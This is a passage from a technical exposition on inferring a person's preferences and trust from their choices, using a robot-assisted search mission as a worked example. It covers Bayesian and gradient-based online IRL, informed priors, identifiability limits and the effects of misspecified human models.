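The recursion assumes that w stays fixed throughout the mission. If w changes, old evidence slows the estimate's adjustment. Suppose the person rejects the armoured robot five times at sites like the one in the example, and then their w rises from 0.3 to 0.9, perhaps after an injury. The five rejections favour 0.3 over 0.9 by a factor of about 300 billion. If the agent kept recommending the robot and t stayed at 0.6, the person would have to accept 53 times before 0.9 became as probable as 0.3. If the agent had started to advise against the robot, the person would refuse that advice, and six refusals would be enough.

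The usual solution is to add a step between updates that accounts for how the hidden quantity may have changed. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this for a robot arm that a person steers with the robot's help. The robot keeps a list of goals the person might have, each weighted by its current probability. After each human action, it updates the weights with Bayes' rule, as in the search mission. A transition model then predicts which goals could come next. For instance, after the person steers the arm to open an oven, the new list might include putting food in it. This combination of weighted candidates, Bayesian updates and a transition model is called a particle filter.

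For a reward weight, the transition model could be much simpler. Before each site, the agent could replace its distribution with a mixture of 95% of the old one and 5% of a uniform one. With four candidates, each weight would then start every update with a probability of at least 1.25%, and the agent could respond to a change within a few choices. However, the estimate would be less precise for people whose weights don't change.

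### Keeping only one estimate

The grid update in the search mission depends on having few candidates. Other online methods are designed for problems with many unknown reward parameters, and they have different trade-offs.

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, gave up the posterior. Their agent stores one vector of reward parameters, θ, and predicts the person's next action with the Boltzmann model. When it sees the actual action, it changes θ slightly to make that action more probable:

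θ_new = θ + α × ∇L(θ)

L is the logarithm of the probability of the observed action. Its gradient, ∇L, points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step.

At the example site, without any advice, an estimate of w = 0.5 gives an 18% probability that the person will use the armoured robot. If they do use it, the gradient is 17 × 0.82 = 13.9, and with α = 0.01 the estimate rises to 0.64. If they go in without it, which was the more likely choice, the estimate falls only to 0.47. Surprising choices therefore change the estimate more, as they do in Bayesian inference.

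A Bayesian agent that has seen 30 consistent choices has a narrow posterior, so one odd choice barely changes its estimate. An agent with a fixed learning rate doesn't track how much evidence supports its estimate, so it would move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.64 at site 31 just as it would at site 1. The fixed rate also lets the agent keep up with changes in a person's preferences, which Li and Burdick expect when a service robot works for someone over a long period.

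In a task with several steps, the gradient is harder to calculate. The value of an action depends on the value of the best action in the next state, and this maximum has a kink wherever a different action becomes the best. Li and Burdick replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. One version raises the values to the power k, adds them and takes the k-th root. For values of 8 and 6, this gives 10 with k = 2 and 8.04 with k = 10, approaching the true maximum of 8 as k grows. The agent can then calculate the gradient of every action's value by sweeping repeatedly through the states, much as it calculates the values themselves. Li and Burdick call this method Bellman gradient iteration.

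Gradient steps can get stuck at a local optimum, so the agent starts from several random points and outputs the reward function that makes the observed action most probable. The agent uses little memory because it keeps only the latest observation and the current parameters. But it must plan again for every starting point after each observation, so the amount of computation per observation is constant, though not necessarily small.

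Li and Burdick tested the method in two simulated 10×10 grid environments, with 150,000 state-action pairs in each and 30 starting points. The correlation between the learned and true rewards rose as the agent saw more data. They also simulated a cleaning robot that observed 5,000 actions to learn where a person spends time at home. With a neural network as the reward function, it used less energy than a robot that cleaned everywhere equally. One person provides far less data in a mission of 40 sites. At the learning rate they used for linear rewards in the grid tests (0.00001), 40 observations would hardly change the estimate. The method also returns a single reward function, so an agent can't use it to tell whether it knows enough to act.

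### Exact updates in continuous interaction

In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026) kept the posterior and chose a different likelihood that made it easy to update. A differential game is a model in which two or more players act continuously on a shared system, each trying to minimise their own cost over time. A person and a robot steering the same vehicle could be modelled this way. One player, or an outside observer, tries to learn another player's costs from the system's motion and each player's inputs.

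Along an optimal path, the cost a player is paying at each moment equals the rate at which their remaining future cost falls. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation expresses this condition mathematically. Bianchin and colleagues write the unknown costs as weighted sums of known features, such as the square of a position. The condition, together with a matching one for the player's input, then becomes a linear equation:

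y = ΦW + noise

W contains the unknown weights, while y and Φ come from measurements. The noise covers measurement errors, features that don't quite fit and behaviour that isn't quite optimal. The likelihood therefore depends on how closely the player's behaviour satisfies an equation, whereas the Boltzmann likelihood depends on which action they choose.

Bajgar and colleagues note that a Bayesian IRL posterior has an exact formula in only a few special cases. A linear equation with Gaussian noise provides one, because a Gaussian prior then gives a Gaussian posterior. With a single unknown weight, prior mean m, prior variance S and noise variance σ², the update is

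K = SΦ / (Φ²S + σ²)

new mean = m + K(y − Φm)

new variance = (1 − KΦ)S

The gain K determines how far the mean moves towards the new measurement. If m, S, σ² and Φ all equal 1 and the measurement y is 2, the gain is 0.5, the new mean is 1.5 and the new variance is 0.5. With many weights, S becomes a matrix that also records how the uncertainties in different weights are related. For 15 weights, the agent would store 15 means and 120 variances and covariances, while a grid with 101 values per weight would need about 10³⁰ entries.

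Yes-or-no choices in the search mission don't fit this scheme, because multiplying a Gaussian prior by the probability of an acceptance gives a posterior that isn't Gaussian. An agent would have to approximate that posterior, and when there is only one weight to estimate, using the grid is simpler.

Bianchin and colleagues also use the posterior to forecast behaviour. They draw many possible sets of weights from it, simulate what the player would do with each, and put an envelope around the resulting paths. In one test, the observer saw only the first 30 samples of the other player's behaviour and then simulated 10,000 futures of six seconds each. With 99% confidence, the probability that a path drawn from the posterior would leave the envelope was at most 5.31%. This guarantee applies to the real player only if the posterior is right.

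The test conditions favoured the method because both players were simulated and followed equilibrium strategies (each the best response to the other's), and in the linear test the prior was centred on the distribution that generated the true costs. In a second, nonlinear test, the estimates after 500 updates closely matched the true values in the states the system had visited and rightly remained uncertain elsewhere. Bianchin and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

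Their method also assumes that the costs stay fixed, which limits how it can react to a change. With fixed costs and a fixed noise level, the update for S can never increase the uncertainty, however surprising the measurement, although they suggest that behaviour inconsistent with the estimate can show up as such an increase. A surprising measurement can move the mean, but the agent would become less certain only if a transition step were added, which they mention as a possible extension.

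| Method | What the agent stores | What it computes after an observation | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid update, as in the search mission | One probability per candidate weight | One likelihood per candidate | A distribution over w, with its mean as the estimate |
| Bellman gradient iteration (Li and Burdick) | The latest observation and one parameter vector per starting point | A new plan and one gradient step per starting point | One reward function, without uncertainty |
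| Differential-game update (Bianchin and colleagues) | A mean and a covariance matrix | One prediction and one linear correction | A Gaussian distribution over cost weights, and forecasts of behaviour |

### Building the first prior from earlier participants

The recursion needs a starting distribution, which can affect the estimate for much of a mission when choices are few and many are uninformative acceptances. Suppose the agent in the worked example had begun with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40 for the four weights, because most people care more about health than time. After a rejection, its mean estimate of the weight would be 0.51 instead of 0.41.

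Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang built the informed prior in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* by averaging the results of inference on data from their 2022 experiment. In that experiment, which used an earlier version of the search mission, 45 participants each searched 100 houses with advice from a drone and reported their trust after every house. These reports provide a value for t. The prior was skewed towards saving health.

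Averaging different people's posteriors is better than treating all their choices as one person's. If half the participants had w = 0.3 and half had w = 0.9, the average would keep both peaks. Pooling the choices would produce a single narrow peak, probably at a weight nobody had, and the agent would be slow to move away from it.

But the average posterior is more spread out than the real population, because it includes the agent's uncertainty about each participant. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every earlier participant had w = 0.9 and the agent had seen only one choice from each, at the site in the worked example. Almost all of them would have accepted the advice, but the average posterior would give 0.9 a probability of only 0.31. Observing a hundred choices per person reduces this problem, but less for participants with high trust, because their acceptances leave their posteriors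 close to uniform. The shape of the average therefore comes mainly from people who didn't trust the drone much.

The agent can sharpen the average by using it as the prior for a second pass over the same data, then averaging again. In the extreme case, the second pass raises the probability of the weight 0.9 from 0.31 to 0.37, and further passes continue to raise it. Repeating this moves the estimate towards the population distribution that makes the observed choices most probable. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses the term empirical Bayes for the general approach of estimating a single population distribution by a criterion such as maximum likelihood. Unlike the plain average, the best-fitting distribution can give zero probability to weights that none of a limited number of participants happened to have, and later evidence cannot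 raise a probability from zero.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prefer hierarchical Bayes, which keeps the agent uncertain about the population distribution. They place a prior, called a hyperprior, on possible population distributions. Each person's reward function and rationality coefficient are draws from the population distribution, so the agent can learn from earlier people how reliably a new one is likely to choose. The simplest algorithm draws many candidate populations from the hyperprior, draws a reward function and a coefficient for each person from each candidate, and weights each candidate by how probable it makes all the recorded behaviour. The agent's prior for the next person is broad when it has seen only a few people, and narrows as it sees more people who are alike.

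None of these methods helps if the new person comes from a different population or faces a different task. Participants in the later experiments with the informed prior came from the same university population as those in 2022, and Bhat and colleagues point out that an accurate prior would be harder to build for a more diverse group. The task also changed slightly, with the armoured robot taking about 10 seconds to deploy in 2022 and about 15 in the later experiments. The informed prior therefore carries over only if the agent's time penalties reflect the difference.

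## Reward functions that choices cannot tell apart

More choices usually reduce the influence of the prior, but not on the relative probability of two reward functions that assign the same probabilities to all choices. Both get the same likelihood at every update, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many choices the agent sees. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out, and only partially identifiable if several candidates would remain.

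The remaining ambiguity can be harmless, depending on what the agent uses the reward function to compute. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. If all the reward functions in a group also lead to the same result, such as the same best policy, the agent can use any of them.

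### What Boltzmann-rational choice leaves open

Suppose the agent knows κ and how the environment works, and has watched the person long enough to know exactly how often they take each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues consider reward functions R(s, a, s′) that depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. They prove that the agent can then determine the reward function up to potential shaping, redistribution over successor states, or a combination of the two.

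Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward for entering a state adds that state's potential, discounted by one step, and the reward for the next step subtracts it. Along any path, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. The values of all actions available in a state therefore fall by the same amount, which leaves Boltzmann probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences in value. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

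As an illustration, take a world with two states, A and B, where the person can stay or move. Let γ be 0.9, and let the original reward be 1 for every step that ends in B and 0 for every step that ends in A. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 gives:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 |

The original reward describes someone who enjoys all the time they spend in B. The shaped reward describes someone who enjoys arriving in B, gets nothing from being there and hates leaving. Under both rewards, the better action in each state is worth 1 more than the other, so with κ = 1 both people choose it 73% of the time.

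Redistribution over successor states changes how an action's reward depends on the next state without changing its average. Suppose an attempt to move from A succeeds half the time. The reward might be 2 for success and 0 for failure, or 0 for success and 2 for failure. Both average 1, so the person attempts the move equally often under either reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier analyses missed this ambiguity because they didn't let the reward depend on the next state.

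In the search mission, a person who goes in unprotected loses 10w if there is a threat and nothing otherwise. Another person might lose 10wp at every site they enter unprotected, whether or not there is a threat, because they dislike entering a place that the drone reports as dangerous. Both people have the same average loss at every site, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices. The agent that Bhat and colleagues built doesn't have to consider the second person's reward function, because its designers fixed the form of the reward and left only w unknown.

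### Why perfect choices reveal less

An observer learns less about the reward function of someone who always takes the best action than of someone who makes Boltzmann-distributed mistakes. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimal behaviour is consistent with any value for each state and any positive gap between the best action and each inferior one. In the two-state world, staying in B could be better than leaving by 0.01 or by 1,000.

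With κ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person would take the better action 50.2% of the time if the difference were 0.01, 73% if it were 1 and 99.3% if it were 5. The frequency of mistakes therefore measures how much the person cares. Mistakes also take the person to places that an optimal person would never visit. An optimal person's choices show only that the rewards there are too low to make a visit worthwhile.

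This advantage exists only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a difference, and that their results assume unlimited data from a correct model.

### When the ambiguity matters

An agent that only needs the best policy for the environment it has observed can ignore both shaping and redistribution, because neither changes which action is best.

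Redistribution becomes a problem when the transition probabilities change. When an attempt to move succeeds 50% of the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure averages 1, as does 0 for success and 2 for failure, or −8 for success and 10 for failure. If the success rate rises to 90%, the averages become 1.8, 0.2 and −6.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, perfect data from one put no limit on the action's average reward in the other. Even a small difference is enough, such as the one between a simulator and the real task. The result applies only if rewards can depend on the next state, so a designer can avoid it by assuming that they do not, provided this is true of the person's reward.

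Potential shaping leaves a person's choices unchanged under any transition probabilities, but only at the γ used to compute the shaping. Suppose the potential of B is 20 instead of 10. At γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 19 for entering B, −1 for each further step there and −20 for leaving, and a person with this reward behaves exactly like one with the original reward. If γ rises to 0.99 and these shaped rewards stay the same, later penalties for remaining in B carry more weight, and the best policy is to stay in A forever. Under the original reward, the best policy is still to go to B. An agent that learned the shaped reward from a person with γ = 0.9 and then planned for them with γ = 0.99 would therefore keep them in A, even though they prefer B.

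The ambiguity can also matter with no change in the environment, if the agent needs the reward for more than choosing a policy. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitating a person from finding out what the person wants, and only the second requires the person's true intentions. In the search mission, the agent judges its advice by how it turned out. Suppose it recommends the armoured robot at a site with a threat probability of 0.7, the person has w = 0.7, and the site turns out to be empty. The person who only minds injury has lost 3 with no benefit, while the anxious person has lost 3 but avoided a loss of 4.9. The agent should therefore lower its estimate of trust if the advice failed the first person and raise it if the advice helped the second, but it cannot learn which person it is advising from any number of choices.

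### Which weights the search mission can separate

Even after the designers fix the form of the reward, a person's choices may not distinguish every value of the weight w. If the person is perfectly rational and ignores the advice, each choice shows only whether their w is above or below 1/(1 + p).

| Threat probability p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is better if w exceeds | 1 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

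A person with w = 0.7 uses the robot at sites with threat probability p = 0.5 and goes in without it at sites with p = 0.3, so their choices imply that w is between 0.67 and 0.77. Repeating these sites does not narrow this range, because only sites with p between 0.3 and 0.5 can.

The dividing line between going in protected and unprotected never falls below a health weight of 0.5, even when a threat is certain. People with health weights of 0.1 and 0.45 therefore both go in unprotected everywhere, although the first cares nine times as much about time as about health and the second cares about them almost equally. After observing either person for the whole mission, an agent that started with a uniform prior and correctly assumes perfect rationality will still have a uniform distribution over weights below 0.5.

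In the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, the drone's reports also make weights in the middle range hard to tell apart. Their distribution peaks at 0.1 when the site is empty and at 0.9 when it contains a threat. Most dividing lines are therefore near 0.91 or 0.53, so a rational person's choices would mainly show whether a weight is below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.91, or above 0.91.

Noisy choice makes the low weights distinguishable in principle. For a Boltzmann-rational person who decides alone, the logarithm of the odds of using the robot is

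log-odds = 10κ[w(1 + p) − 1]

The probability of using the robot rises with w everywhere, including below 0.5. With κ = 1 and p = 0.7, a person with w = 0.4 uses the robot by mistake 3.9% of the time, and a person with w = 0.2 only 0.14% of the time. Over 40 such sites, the probability of never using it is 20% for w = 0.4 and 95% for w = 0.2. Never using the robot during a mission is therefore weak evidence for w = 0.2 over w = 0.4, by a factor of about 4.7. More noise doesn't necessarily make the weights easier to tell apart, since at κ = 0 everyone uses the robot half the time.

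### The scale of the reward and the rationality coefficient

The calculation above assumed that the agent knows κ. In the Boltzmann model, κ and the reward appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving κ leaves all choice probabilities the same. The agent therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

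This matters if the agent compares how much two people care, or weighs the person's reward against its own, but not if it only needs to know which action the person prefers. A common solution is to fix the scale by convention. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, require the rewards of all states to be non-negative and add up to 1, and then infer κ along with them. In the search mission, the scale is fixed because the weights w and 1 − w add up to 1 and the costs are known.

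Even with the scale fixed, choices at a single threat probability can't separate κ from w. At p = 0.7, someone with w = 0.7 and κ = 1 uses the robot 87% of the time, and so does someone with w = 0.9 and κ = 0.36. At p = 0.2, the first person uses it 17% of the time and the second 57%. Two threat probabilities are enough because the log-odds of using the robot are a straight line in p, with slope 10κw and intercept −10κ(1 − w). The slope minus the intercept is 10κ, and the slope divided by that difference is w.

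This requires the person to make some mistakes. As κ grows without limit, the frequencies approach 0% and 100%, and the choices show only where the dividing lines are.

### Trust and agreement

A person can accept a recommendation because they trust the agent or because they independently agree with it. Suppose the agent recommends the robot at many sites with p = 0.7 and the person accepts 95% of the time. With κ = 1, this rate fits a person with t = 0 and w = 0.76, who ignores the agent and happens to agree. It also fits a person with t = 0.6 and w = 0.70, or one with t = 0.9 and w = 0.58. The last person's weight is just below the dividing line, so they would be slightly better off without the robot.

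The agent could separate these cases by sometimes recommending the opposite action at the same threat probability. If the person uses the robot with probability q when they decide alone, the two acceptance rates are

P(accept "use it") = t + (1 − t)q

P(accept "go in without it") = t + (1 − t)(1 − q)

The acceptance rates for recommendations to use the robot and recommendations against using it add up to 1 + t, whatever q is. If the person accepts 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second, then t is 0.6. If the agent gave both kinds of advice at two threat probabilities, it would have four acceptance rates from which to find three unknowns (t, w and κ), leaving one rate to check the model.

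In practice, this experiment needs many sites. Even ten sites for each kind of advice would give an estimate of t with a standard error of about 0.17. The agent would also have to give advice it thinks is wrong for the person half of the time, and bad advice lowers the trust it is trying to measure.

Another solution is to ask the person. In their 12-person experiment, Bhat and colleagues had participants set a trust slider between 0 and 100 after every site, with the mission clock paused, and counted agreements with the advice separately. Participants also set a slider between health and time before each mission. These answers provide information that choices lack, but the agent needs an assumption to use them, such as that 60 on the slider means a 60% chance of following advice without weighing it. Reported trust may also depend on agreement. Bhat and colleagues expected the two to rise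 together, and a person may well report trust in an adviser because it keeps recommending what they already wanted to do.

### Preferences and biases

Varying the threat probability separates w from κ only if the person believes the drone's reports. A person with w = 0.8 and κ = 1.5 who treats every threat as 58% as likely as the drone reports has the same log-odds at every site as a person with w = 0.7 and κ = 1 who believes the reports. The agent can't tell the two apart however many sites it observes, yet it should advise them differently. At p = 0.3, the dividing line is w = 0.77, so if the drone is right, the robot is the better choice for the first person and the worse choice for the second.

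Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and must infer the pair that produced it.

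Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits the person's choices, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy. An agent trying to serve the person therefore cannot guarantee low regret, which is the difference between the best achievable value and the value the agent achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the agent does, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

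A natural response is to use a prior that favours simple pairs, since scientists usually prefer the simple explanations among the many that fit any set of data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this response. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

1. Any compatible pair is at least about as complex as the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward function and get the policy back.
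2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives reward 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises immediate reward. A third reverses both parts of that pair, so that the person hates everything they do and always picks what they like least. These are therefore among the simplest explanations possible.
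3. The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences.
4. Even if a prior somehow excluded the absurd pairs, it could not separate the true pair from its exact opposite, in which the reward function has the reverse sign and the planner reverses the sign back. The extra program needed is tiny.

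In the Boltzmann model, reversing the signs of both the reward and κ leaves their product unchanged. A careful person who wants to stay healthy and save time therefore makes the same choices as someone who wants injuries and delays but is reliably bad at getting them. Researchers exclude the second person by assuming that κ is positive, but the choices provide no evidence for that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are plausible and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They compare the problem with Hume's claim that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. But people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation.

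The third step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human judgements about rationality and the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule. The argument also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the true pair a one-character name. They need a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Neither problem affects the claim that behaviour alone is compatible with every reward function, which follows directly from the definitions.

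Several approaches address the argument in practice by adding assumptions. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, from a list they chose. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited computing power in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard to carry out and that it equates human goals with those of evolution. They also reject accepting people's own judgements of their rationality, because even the order of the questions can change those judgements.

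They were more hopeful about learning the planner from data by starting with a noisily rational one and adjusting it to fit a biased person. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

All of these approaches require the observer to assume something, so they don't contradict the theorem. But the theorem doesn't imply that the assumptions must be strong. In the search mission, a positive κ, known costs and accurate beliefs about threats are enough to identify w from unaided choices. The damage from a wrong assumption depends on the type of error.

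### Changing what the person faces

Some of the other ambiguities shrink when the agent sees the person in different situations. In the two-state world with a 50% success rate, the agent can learn only that the rewards for success and failure average 1. If the person also acts in a version with a 90% success rate, the agent has a second equation and can solve for both rewards, apart from any shaping. Potential shaping remains if the reward can depend on the next state, because such shaping leaves choices unchanged under all transition probabilities with the same γ.

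Kleine Büning and colleagues study an agent that can create such variety itself. The agent announces its policy before each episode, and the person plans around it. The agent's policy is part of the person's environment, so by choosing a policy, the agent in effect designs a new MDP for the person.

Rewards in this work depend only on the state, which rules out redistribution and limits shaping. Choices still can't distinguish a reward function from one made by adding a constant to all its rewards or multiplying them by a positive number. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the person responds optimally and the agent can produce any transition probabilities, then in some environment the person's response leaves only this ambiguity. Optimal behaviour can therefore reveal the relative sizes of rewards in an environment that balances the right options against each other. The agent can't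 find that environment directly, because it depends on the reward function the agent is trying to learn, but the agent can test any particular guess in a single episode.

Few agents have this much control over their surroundings, so the paper also gives a method that needs less of it. The agent picks a reward function at random from those that fit all the person's responses so far, follows the best policy for it, and uses the person's next response to rule out more candidates. Its average regret falls to zero provided that, whenever a candidate would lead the agent and the person to act badly, at least one of the person's best responses would be suboptimal under that candidate.

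The experiments used random MDPs and a 7×7 maze. In the maze, the agent opens two doors at each step while its partner steers a cart towards three rewards whose locations only the partner knows. A comparison learner saw only the partner's responses to the first policy. With optimal partners, the agent that varied its policy had much lower regret after a few episodes. With Boltzmann-rational partners, extra observations from the same environment improved the estimate, but those from new environments improved it much more. The partners were simulated and knew the agent's policy in advance, whereas a person working with an unfamiliar agent would not know its policy.

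The agent in the search mission can't do this because it can only give advice. Variation in threat probability from site to site has a similar effect, but it can't move the dividing line below 0.5.

### Asking chosen questions

An agent can also ask the person about hypothetical situations. These questions needn't come with advice, so trust doesn't affect the answers, and they can isolate parts of an experience. In the two-state world, the agent could ask whether the person prefers one step of staying in B or one step of staying in A. The person with the original reward would choose B 73% of the time, while the person with the shaped reward would have no preference.

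Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition, provided that the partial trajectories can be of any length and the choices have Boltzmann noise with a known κ. Comparisons between whole trajectories, each beginning at a starting state, cannot rule out shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. The first result requires the person to judge each partial trajectory only by the rewards within it. Someone who prefers entering B because they would enjoy being there afterwards is instead reporting a value, which includes later rewards.

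Each answer to a comparison provides at most one bit, so the agent should choose its questions carefully. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, select the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward function)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the agent can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the reward function, so the agent avoids questions that the person would answer almost at random. The best questions have answers that are nearly certain under each candidate reward function but differ between candidates.

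In the worked example with four candidate weights, asking what the person would do at a site with p = 0.7 gives 0.66 bits of information, the same as observing a choice they make there without advice. Asking about a site with p = 0.2 gives only 0.34 bits.

Zhou and Biyik apply this to reward functions that are neural networks. Their method keeps a Gaussian distribution over 200 numbers that control the network, and updates it after each answer with an approximate version of the linear correction that Bianchin and colleagues use. In 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions allowed in each, it predicted unseen preferences as well as or better than four alternatives. Training was about five times faster than with the usual approach of training several networks. Of the ways they tried to choose questions, only information gain did at least as well as random choice for all five methods.

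The labels in the main tests came from a program that followed the Boltzmann model, so these results show efficient learning from people who fit the model's assumptions. With labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the annotators having different preferences, since their method is designed for one person at a time. Their main tests compared only segments of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward of every step would add the same amount to both segments, so no number of these comparisons could reveal the constant.

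### How fast the rest can be learned

The agent's error on the parts of the reward that the data can reveal shrinks as data accumulate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how fast this happens when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as it is in the search mission. Their model assumes the person balances reward against keeping their actions random, in proportions fixed in advance, and is closely related to the Boltzmann model with a known κ. The error bounds hold even if the real person doesn't behave this way, but they then describe how fast the estimate approaches the weights that best fit the person's behaviour.

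The analysis uses the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from the best ones. The loss may be completely flat in some directions. Two sets of weights predict the same behaviour if and only if they differ only along a flat direction, and these directions are the same wherever one starts. The observer can therefore identify them in advance and estimate the weights only along the remaining directions.

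In the remaining directions, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The excess risk, which measures how much worse the fitted model predicts than the best available one, also falls as 1/n. Earlier guarantees for IRL gave only 1/√n, so cutting the excess risk to a tenth would have taken 100 times as much data instead of 10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights when the model is right and the environment has no randomness. The paper is purely theoretical, and the rate applies only once n is large enough.

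These results weight the error by the curvature, so a large error in a nearly flat direction adds little to the total. In the search mission, the curvature with respect to w depends on w itself. With κ = 1, p = 0.7 and no advice, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error after 40 choices of about 0.03 for a person with w = 0.7, 0.11 for w = 0.3 and 0.25 for w = 0.2. When w = 0.2, 40 choices would therefore show little more than that w is low. The agent would need more than 80 times as many choices to estimate w = 0.2 as precisely as w = 0.7.

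## Errors from a wrong model of how people choose

If the agent is wrong about how a person turns preferences into choices, more data can make it more confident without making it more accurate.

### Random and systematic mistakes

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for random mistakes, such as occasionally pressing the wrong button. With the right κ, these mistakes average out, so the estimate of w approaches the true value as choices accumulate.

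A systematic mistake pushes a person's choices in the same direction every time. Suppose a person with w = 0.8 and κ = 1 believes that threats are half as likely as the drone reports. At a site with a reported threat probability of 0.7, they use the armoured robot 69% of the time when they decide alone. An agent that assumes they accept the reported probability would expect this rate from someone with w = 0.64. After 40 such choices, its posterior would be centred near 0.64 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the true weight would be eight standard deviations away. More choices would narrow the posterior around the wrong value.

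A wrong model of trust can also cause systematic errors. Guo and colleagues simulated a mission and varied whether the robot had the right model of what people do when they don't follow its advice. More accurate threat detection improved the team's performance when the model was right, but sometimes didn't when it was wrong. The two models differ mostly when trust is low, so a robot with the wrong one could then make bad recommendations however well it detected threats. When trust started relatively high, better detection helped with either model.

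### Assuming the wrong κ

Random mistakes average out only if the agent expects the right number of them. Suppose a person has w = 0.9 and κ = 0.3, trust is 0.6, and the agent recommends the robot at a site with p = 0.7. The agent again considers four equally probable weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The person slips and goes in without the robot. An agent that correctly assumes κ is 0.3 lowers its mean estimate from 0.60 to 0.49, and the slip favours a weight of 0.3 over 0.9 by a factor of about 5. An agent that assumes κ is 1 lowers its estimate to 0.41, and the factor is about 200, as in the earlier example.

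This person would reject the advice at about 3 of 40 such sites. With κ = 1, the agent would expect someone with w = 0.9 to reject it less than once in ten missions. The table shows what each agent would believe after 37 acceptances and 3 rejections.

| w | Posterior with the correct κ of 0.3 | Posterior with an assumed κ of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.08% |
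| 0.7 | 28% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 (true) | 70% | 0.04% |

The agent with the wrong κ is almost certain of the wrong weight. If it could consider every value of w, it would settle near 0.68. At a single threat probability, the inferred weight falls on the correct side of the dividing line, but its distance from the line is the true weight's distance times the ratio of the true κ to the assumed κ. So the agent still gives this person the right advice at p = 0.7, where the line is at 0.59. At p = 0.3, where the line is at 0.77, it would wrongly conclude that they are better off without the robot.

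Assuming too low a κ slows learning. Suppose the person really has κ = 1 and accepts the robot at every site with p = 0.7. With the right κ, the agent needs 8 acceptances before a weight of 0.9 becomes 20 times as probable as 0.5. If it assumes κ = 0.1, it needs 37, which is nearly the whole mission. In the long run, too low a κ also exaggerates preferences. If this person's w were 0.7, an agent that assumed κ = 0.5 would eventually estimate it as 0.81, because it would infer that someone who chooses so carelessly must care a lot about health to choose the robot so often.

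### Does a nearly correct model give a nearly correct reward?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how errors in the model of the person affect the inferred reward. The learner outputs the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model predicts the person's choice probabilities exactly and grows as the model gives lower probability to actions the person often takes. It measures the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

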